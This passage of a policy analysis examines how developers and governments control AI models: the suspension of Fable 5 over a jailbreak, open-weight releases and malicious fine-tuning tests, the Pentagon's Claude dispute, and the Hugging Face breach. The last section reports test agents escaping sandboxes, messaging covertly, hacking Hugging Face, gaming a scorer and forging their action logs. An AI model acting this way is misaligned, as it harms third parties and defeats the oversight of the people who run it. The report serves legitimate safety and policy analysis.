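Anthropic also promised to give US officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and contribute staff and computing power to joint research. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI had likewise promised more checks before release. But the US government had already helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. More time might have uncovered the Amazon technique, but testers cannot find every technique in advance.

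Anthropic therefore prepared for later discoveries, with a new programme for researchers to report jailbreaks and a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it also began drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The four criteria are how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion. The scale needs outside review because the companies drafting it sell the models, but even an imperfect scale would have given both sides something more definite to argue about.

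It is doubtful whether the suspension made anyone safer. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that it did not, and that it took a useful tool from defenders. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, assumed in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* that other frontier models were at most a few months behind anyway. In the government's favour, suspending a model served through an API is reversible. If officials could not yet tell whether a bypass was trivial or disastrous, switching the model off while they found out meant 18 days without access, and leaving it on might have done much more harm. That defence works best for a short suspension, and it weakens once the developer has shown that less capable models can do the same thing.

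### The same order against published weights

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people around the world would have had copies by the time Lutnick's letter arrived. Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to remove its download page and might have pressed American hosting companies to remove theirs. Neither step would have affected copies already abroad, and anyone running a copy could have chosen not to use Anthropic's new classifier.

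The Amazon technique would hardly have mattered, because anyone could have run the model without Fable's classifiers. The public would have had something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

Commerce had the practical power to stop access to Fable, but its legal power to control access was more doubtful than its power to control weights. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. But Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control limited to them would have affected the company's foreign employees and almost none of its customers. Published weights do cross borders, but the export rules exempt widely disseminated software, and Reddie observes that open-weight models have so far escaped restriction because nobody can contain them after publication.

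For users, the API compares less favourably. A company in London that used the model through the API lost it overnight because of a dispute in Washington, but could have kept working if it had downloaded the model. Ball found it absurd that the administration was willing to export advanced AI chips to China but would bar Britain from the best American models. Foreign governments and businesses could reasonably conclude that open-weight models, even somewhat weaker ones, are safer to rely on for important work. If enough of them do, the order will have pushed users towards models that no government can withdraw.

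### Borrowing the developer's off switch

Commerce couldn't switch Fable off itself. But Anthropic had built the means to withdraw a model from everyone within hours, and the government needed only the authority, or an arguable claim to it, to make the company use them. When a developer keeps control of a served model, any government with power over the developer can use that control too. That could be valuable in a real emergency, especially if the company were reluctant to give up the revenue.

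But the procedure had few protections against misuse. Kessler confirmed that no other agencies had formally reviewed the letter, though the rules did not require them to, and the public learned of it only because Anthropic announced it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. Its motives were open to suspicion because the administration was already fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Ball as saying on X that he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

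Anthropic did not object to the government having this power. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. The company wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this order did not meet that standard. Rozenshtein likewise argued that Congress would have to set standards if the government meant to treat frontier models as assets it could switch on and off.

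Such a statute could require the government to give the developer its evidence in writing, allow a very short emergency suspension, and require an independent technical review before extending it. It could also require officials to consider narrower corrections first. For Fable, these might have included temporarily blocking all cybersecurity requests, which would have left most users unaffected.

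The June executive order on AI had set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with the government before release. Representative Ami Bera asked what would happen if the next developer declined to take part, and Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". After June, a developer deciding whether to join the scheme had to consider that the government could shut its model down after release. Members of both parties asked whether the bureau should write general rules instead of sending private letters. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

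## Open-weight releases: gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off, train a new classifier and switch the model back on because it had never published the weights. A developer that publishes weights gives up all of those options at once. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much more capable model.

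### Two delays

OpenAI first planned to publish its open model in June 2025. Sam Altman postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025), a reason with no obvious connection to safety. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he delayed it again, writing that OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he did not know how long this would take. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) quotes his explanation that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark, who wrote, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not later retire the model as it does the models it serves.

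OpenAI published two models on 5 August. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip, while the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing, or to be better at causing harm, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards "or to revoke access". On the same day, the company announced a $500,000 prize fund for outsiders who found new safety problems. Their findings could improve later models, but OpenAI could not repair copies already downloaded.

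### Attacking the model before publishing it

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI thought this missed the main danger, because a determined attacker would alter the model first. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss themselves, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain a model like gpt-oss but not build one from scratch.

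They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and another for hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, which OpenAI hosted. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

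The biology training substantially improved the model's results, but the retrained model beat o3 on only one of four internal tests, by one point. In external tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. The hacking training barely helped. No version could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints, mostly because the model managed its time badly and struggled with its tools. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area.

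OpenAI held gpt-oss to a stricter standard than it applies to models it serves itself, assessing it on the assumption that someone would remove every safeguard. A few weeks earlier, it had released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High capability in biology, through its own service, where it could put safeguards around the model and change them later.

The study may still have underestimated the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI can repeat its tests and tighten its safeguards as people find ways to get more out of a model it serves through an API, but its estimate for gpt-oss has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

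Because OpenAI could do little after release, it gave more weight than usual to how much gpt-oss would add to what other open models already offered. It concluded that gpt-oss would add little. This test is reasonable for a single release but risky if the whole industry relies on it, as Wallace and colleagues recognise. If each developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, open models could reach High or even Critical without any one release looking like a large step.

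### Kimi K3.1 Pro: access first, weights later

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro available in its apps and API on 23 October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the full weights by 4 November, and the company published them that day on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. People could then download them for what TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) calls "independent deployment". Opening access and publishing the weights were separate decisions. Moonshot could still change or withdraw the model it served during the twelve days between them, but it could not reverse the publication of the weights.

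Outsiders can test a model in the interval between the opening of access and the release of its weights. Moonshot had also released the previous version, Kimi K3, in two stages, opening access on 16 July and promising the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the entire attack in one of ten attempts. It also performed better than GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills.

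Moonshot published K3's weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The test results were mixed enough to make that choice defensible. But the testers had only a week, could run only some of their evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and had no power to stop publication. Moonshot had also announced its deadline before it could know what they would find. A pre-release interval like this would be a better safeguard if the developer committed to the tests first and set the release date afterward.

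### Removing hacking skills from the weights

Moonshot took one precaution with K3.1 Pro that it could not have added after releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training progressed. It traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

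Moonshot then compared models trained with and without the material. Each had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and succeeded only if it could run code of its choice on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results, which all come from Moonshot's own tests.

| Model | Tasks solved |
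|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed and dropped it from above DeepSeek's model to below it. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Most of the improvement over K3 seems to have come from material that Moonshot could not remove without damaging the product, since a model good at reading and fixing code is also good at breaking it.

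OpenAI had a similar experience with biology. It roughly halved the text from several biological sources in gpt-oss's training data, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues saw a possible upside in this, since attackers may not gain much quickly by putting such data back.

Removing training data should still be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because someone would have to teach the model a skill it never learned. But anyone who holds the weights can try, and may recover some of the 9.5 points that Moonshot gave up. The evidence so far suggests that developers can reduce a dangerous skill in published weights but have trouble eliminating it when it overlaps with a skill that customers want.

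The cuts also apply to everyone who downloads K3.1 Pro, so a security team gets the same reduced model as a criminal. Anthropic, by contrast, could give vetted defenders access with fewer safeguards than the public gets.

### How far behind open models are

If open-weight models soon match the best served ones, a company that controls its own model only delays the spread of what the model can do, so the length of the delay matters. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of general ability and the day the open model's weights came out.

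| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

By 3 December the gap for K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days, because a month had passed without a better open model. Other estimates are slightly longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

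Amazon Ergo has the same general score as Fable 5, the model that the Commerce Department restricted in June over a bypass found by Amazon researchers. Less than six months after Fable's launch, anyone could download a model that matched its score, and Commerce could not switch that model off by order.

A general score is a poor guide to a particular danger, though. K3 came close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks, but in the government tests it failed to run its own code on a target in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The lag in hacking was evidently longer than the headline figures suggest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against measuring the gap over several years with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the period in which it was designed. Raschka counts only models that the public can use,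 so the companies' private models may be further ahead.

The lag also depends on what developers of API-served models do. If distillation speeds up the followers, catching it early may extend the lag by a few months.

### What a few months are worth

How much a delay helps depends on what defenders can do in that time. A software maker with a head start, like those in Project Glasswing, can often fix a flaw within weeks, so a delay of several months may prevent much harm. Preparing for a new biological threat takes much longer because it may require vaccines, stockpiles and better disease surveillance, so the same delay would give far less protection.

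According to Maier, Moonshot holds that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and defends K3.1 Pro as weaker than closed models released three or more months earlier. By that reasoning, once a served model is released, an open model of similar ability can follow some months later. But this comparison ignores safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers kept its full hacking skills from most users, while anyone running K3.1 Pro on their own machines faces no classifier. An open model can therefore be months behind the frontier and still be the best hacking tool available to someone whom the served models refuse.

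Hardware provides a partial check, because K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters and few people own enough chips to run it. Many users will rent it from a hosting company, which can monitor its customers and close their accounts much as Moonshot can. But a banned customer can move to another host, and a well-funded group can buy its own machines. Users can run smaller models like gpt-oss without buying such machines.

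Control over served models is therefore most useful in the first months of a new capability. It cannot keep the capability scarce for long unless the developers of open models also hold back. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach OpenAI's High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. They called for ways to prevent people from retraining models for certain tasks, and for investment in making society more resilient to biological and cyber attacks. Resilience is the safer investment because it helps against any model, including those already public.

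### The case for publishing weights

Open weights let outsiders study a model without asking its developer. They can retrain the model, examine its internals and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same weights, and a company that dislikes their findings cannot cut off their access. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company put little direct training pressure on the model's written reasoning so that researchers could test whether such reasoning reveals misbehaviour.

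Open weights also make users less dependent on a supplier. OpenAI worked with organisations that wanted to run gpt-oss on their own premises to protect their data. It also argued that open models help smaller organisations and poorer countries that cannot afford proprietary ones. Mozilla gives examples of people who needed something no large company was selling. One is a New Zealand broadcaster that built speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities they came from. Moonshot says open models also help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review.

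The third advantage is the lack of a single off switch. With open weights, the users who lost Fable 5 and GPT-4o could have kept using them. For a model with modest dangerous skills, such as gpt-oss, these benefits probably outweigh the small added risk. The balance changes as models improve, because a hospital can keep using an open model during a political dispute, but nobody can cut off an attacker's access either. The UK institute says the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

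Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Their users can keep the model they have for as long as they like, but most still depend on the developer for a better one.

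## Claude on Pentagon networks: deployed without developer access

A developer can give up control of a model without publishing its weights. In March 2025 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, special versions of Claude, on systems that Anthropic does not run. Anthropic says it cannot monitor, change or switch off these models, so they differ from ordinary served models even though they are not open-weight. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and two courts had to consider how much control the company had over the models.

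### From a contract dispute to a designation

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

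That autumn, while the two sides were discussing a wider deployment, the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

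Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company. The Pentagon then ordered its staff and contractors to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days. Newsday reported that OpenAI struck a deal to supply the military.

### What Anthropic could still reach

The government initially argued to the Californian court in March that Anthropic could "attempt to disable its technology" or alter Claude before or during operations if the company felt the military was crossing its red lines, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says* (2026).

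The main evidence was a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. But Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with the company, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

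Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, states that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch". Its role ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Its staff cannot log in to Pentagon systems or see what users ask. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company also cannot push out updates as an ordinary software maker does. It has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before it replaces the old one.

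Most of these details come from Anthropic's own head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The government was well placed to contradict him, since the models run on its systems, but it did not describe a back door to the California court. Judge Rita Lin concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". In a parallel case in Washington, Michael did list ways Anthropic could affect a model after delivery, including through engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give those engineers access, and that they would work under its supervision.

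Anthropic still influences Claude's behavior on networks it cannot access, because refusals trained into the model's weights work without any connection to the company. Such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Claude Gov has different safeguards, partly so that it does not refuse to process classified material, but Anthropic still decides how to train it.

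### From the off switch to the next version

The government soon changed its argument. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The government now feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" new version.

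Lin took the shift as a sign that the official reasons were a pretext. But the new argument was better than the old one, because it could be true even if Anthropic had no access to the models it had delivered.

In an April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, or through updates. The judges noted that the Pentagon relied on the company for regular updates, and they declined to suspend the designation while the case continued.

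At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it made no difference whether the lawyers discussed the current model or the one the Pentagon would need in three months, which would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. He said the model would still be unpredictable even if everyone forgot about the kill switch. Other companies' models are unpredictable too. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

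Sharon Swingle, for the government, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, replied that a customer who does not trust a supplier can simply stop buying from it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and the third judge, Neomi Rao, also questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

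Whether the Pentagon could detect a poisoned version depends on its tests. Evaluators give each new model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with earlier results and with people's answers. Lin observed that the government never explained why such testing would be insufficient. The tests should catch a model that has become worse at routine tasks, but they could easily miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances.

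Three weeks after the hearing, Anthropic gave the government's worry some support by launching Fable 5 with hidden limits. The effects of one method it described, a small amount of extra training, would stay in the weights when they were copied to a customer's machines. But Anthropic had disclosed those limits, and nobody has produced evidence that it planned to sabotage a military model. Any other supplier could also train a hidden fault into an update.

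### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and a different court reviewed each designation.

| | Section 3252, a Pentagon procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction and other manipulation |
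| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful (27 August) | Upheld, 2–1 (25 September) |

Lin held that the first law concerns covert acts, but Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had not seriously considered milder measures. The evidence included an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, in which he wrote of a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

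Under the broader 2018 law, the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk. Bot Mutiny quotes Katsas, who wrote for the majority, as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In response to the lack of a kill switch, Katsas argued that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic could access a model already in service.

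Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate", which appears in the law alongside "sabotage", as requiring deliberate deception. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is hard to dismiss. All the large developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading might cover almost any of them that had a dispute with the Pentagon.

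On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, the second designation stands, so contractors may not use Claude in work for the Pentagon but may use it for other customers.

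### The customer's objection

A military has good reason not to depend on a system that its supplier can switch off. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, its customers lost a useful tool, but soldiers might die if a commander's intelligence system were switched off during an operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. The institute backed the government in court, but one can accept this point without accepting the government's view of Anthropic.

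The dispute was also about who should make military decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its red lines. If that is true, the Pentagon was right to find the suggestion unworkable. Anthropic denies wanting a veto over operations, and later proposed contract language that ruled one out.

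Running Claude on its own networks gave the Pentagon much of the independence it wanted. It could keep using a version it had tested, even if Anthropic objected to a particular operation, but it could not produce the next version itself. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon wants contractors to grant it the rights to modify and upgrade military AI systems, whether or not they take part. To do this with a frontier model, the Pentagon would need the weights, the training methods and people who could use them, in addition to the legal rights.

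It would be easier to buy from several developers and keep an approved older version as a fallback. In its brief, Anthropic suggested other measures, such as agreeing on acceptance criteria for each model, or excluding Claude only from systems that might involve surveillance or autonomous weapons. The appeals court majority held that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" instead of a slow review of every use. That reasonably supports changing suppliers quickly, though Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition. It is less clear why the Pentagon also needed to label the company a security risk.

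### What the developer has left

A developer's continuing control over a model depends on who runs the servers and whether they will act on the developer's instructions. Offering the model through an API does not guarantee that they will. Amazon runs the servers on which its cloud customers use Claude, but it would take Fable 5 offline when Anthropic asked. On a classified network, the people running the servers answer to the Pentagon, even if users reach Claude through an ordinary API.

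If Claude Gov developed a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, Anthropic would find out only if the Pentagon told it. The Pentagon could stop using the model at once, but a corrected version would first have to be trained, tested and approved. Anthropic also could not run an investigation like the one that exposed the 2025 espionage campaign, because it would have no logs to search.

This makes Anthropic's red lines weaker than the public argument over them might suggest. The company told the court that its usage policy is only a contractual limit, which it cannot enforce technically on Pentagon systems. Its evidence that it cannot interfere is also evidence that its restrictions depend on the Pentagon's willingness to respect them. Such a contract still has value, since officials usually take written terms seriously and may have to answer for breaking them, but Anthropic might never learn of a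 breach.

Supplying future versions gives a developer more influence because, as Katsas noted, a military that wants current AI has to keep coming back for new models. But a government is an unusually hard customer to refuse. Hegseth threatened both to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and to ban it from Pentagon work. When the company held to its terms, the Pentagon designated it and turned to other suppliers.

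The decision to deliver a version therefore matters far more than it does for a model served through an API. Before delivery, Anthropic can change the training, run more tests or refuse to deliver. The risk is narrower than with published weights, because the model goes to a known customer with its own rules and security. But the release gate should still include an assessment of what the model could do if the customer ignored the contract, much as OpenAI tested gpt-oss on the assumption that someone would remove its safeguards. The developer would have to repeat that assessment for every new version it delivers.

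## The Hugging Face breach: harm from models that were never released

In July 2026, models that OpenAI staff were testing on the company's own machines broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which distributes AI models. OpenAI held the weights and logs and could have stopped the tests at any time, whereas Anthropic cannot reach the machines on which the Pentagon runs Claude. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, also took part, without some of the safeguards on the customers' version.

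### Ten weeks from first message to disclosure

OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It ran them as agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and apart from the other agents. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests to find out the most the models could do.

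Agents had been getting around this isolation during training since the spring. They left notes for one another in a shared service for installing software, and some reached the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report give the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training posts the first message, asking others for a missing file |
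| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
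| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI system |
| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the breach. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. After the outage, OpenAI closed the route agents had used to take over the shared service and rebuilt the service. But the leaders handling that incident did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. The agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed.

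Hugging Face detected the attack and had cut off the agents' access by 13 July, six days before an alert led OpenAI to discover its own part in it. The alert was set off by agents that had also targeted OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had taken any of its data. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at once if it had known what they were doing, whereas Hugging Face could only block their access.

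### What the agents took

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging platform. Some private data ended up in public datasets on the site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the harm much further.

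The agents also used four accounts at other online services, with credentials that the account owners had left exposed. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials, and OpenAI could shut the agents down, but neither could undo the copying of private data. Most of the harm was a by-product of the agents trying to pass a test. A model trying to do damage with the same access could have done far more.

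### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited the evaluation group METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joining the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

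Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. But they had inferred from the test's published documentation that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers. They spent days trying to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI (2026) initially said that the agents were after the test solutions themselves, but the outside investigation corrected this.

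Impossible tasks made the problem worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it seldom gave up. Agents often noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, but joined in because it would help the group. A few refused, but more than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part.

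Some agents also learned to make their records show one command while they ran another. METR found this in about 7% of the records, always in small and obvious trials. The agents did this to fool the scorer, and there was seldom any sign that they were trying to deceive people. It is still a concern for a developer that relies on its logs, because a more careful forgery might be hard to detect.

The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which left out most of the earlier warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the research model. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except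 where noted. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editorial choices. METR now wants outside experts to lead or review such investigations, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Stronger safeguards for customers than for staff

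OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believes the safeguards on its public service "would have prevented" the breach. It bases this on tests of three of those safeguards after the event.

OpenAI's classifiers would have flagged the agents' answers to ExploitGym tasks as unsafe. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, has standing instructions and surrounding software that tell a model to stay within its task. In preliminary experiments, these reduced the tendency to attack other systems to less than 1% of its previous level. Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

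GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore under tighter control when paying customers used it than when OpenAI's own researchers tested it. The research model, which did nearly all the damage, had no public version, so a release gate would never have applied to it. OpenAI had given it fewer safeguards than a public model because it was for internal use.

The evidence for OpenAI's claim is weaker than "would have prevented" suggests. OpenAI ran the tests itself and knew what to look for. The classifiers might have prevented the breach simply by blocking ExploitGym, since they would have blocked a customer's request for the same attacks. In its technical report, OpenAI claims only that its safeguards would have "detected" the incident, and detection on 27 June did not stop the agents. Judging the safeguards was outside the investigators' remit, though METR thought the classifiers would probably have blocked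 many of the agents' actions.

OpenAI also had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That system was newer than the one in July, and the company had learned from the incident what to watch for. But the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, so even an ordinary monitor would have had plenty of evidence to detect.

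### Whether the tests needed weaker safeguards

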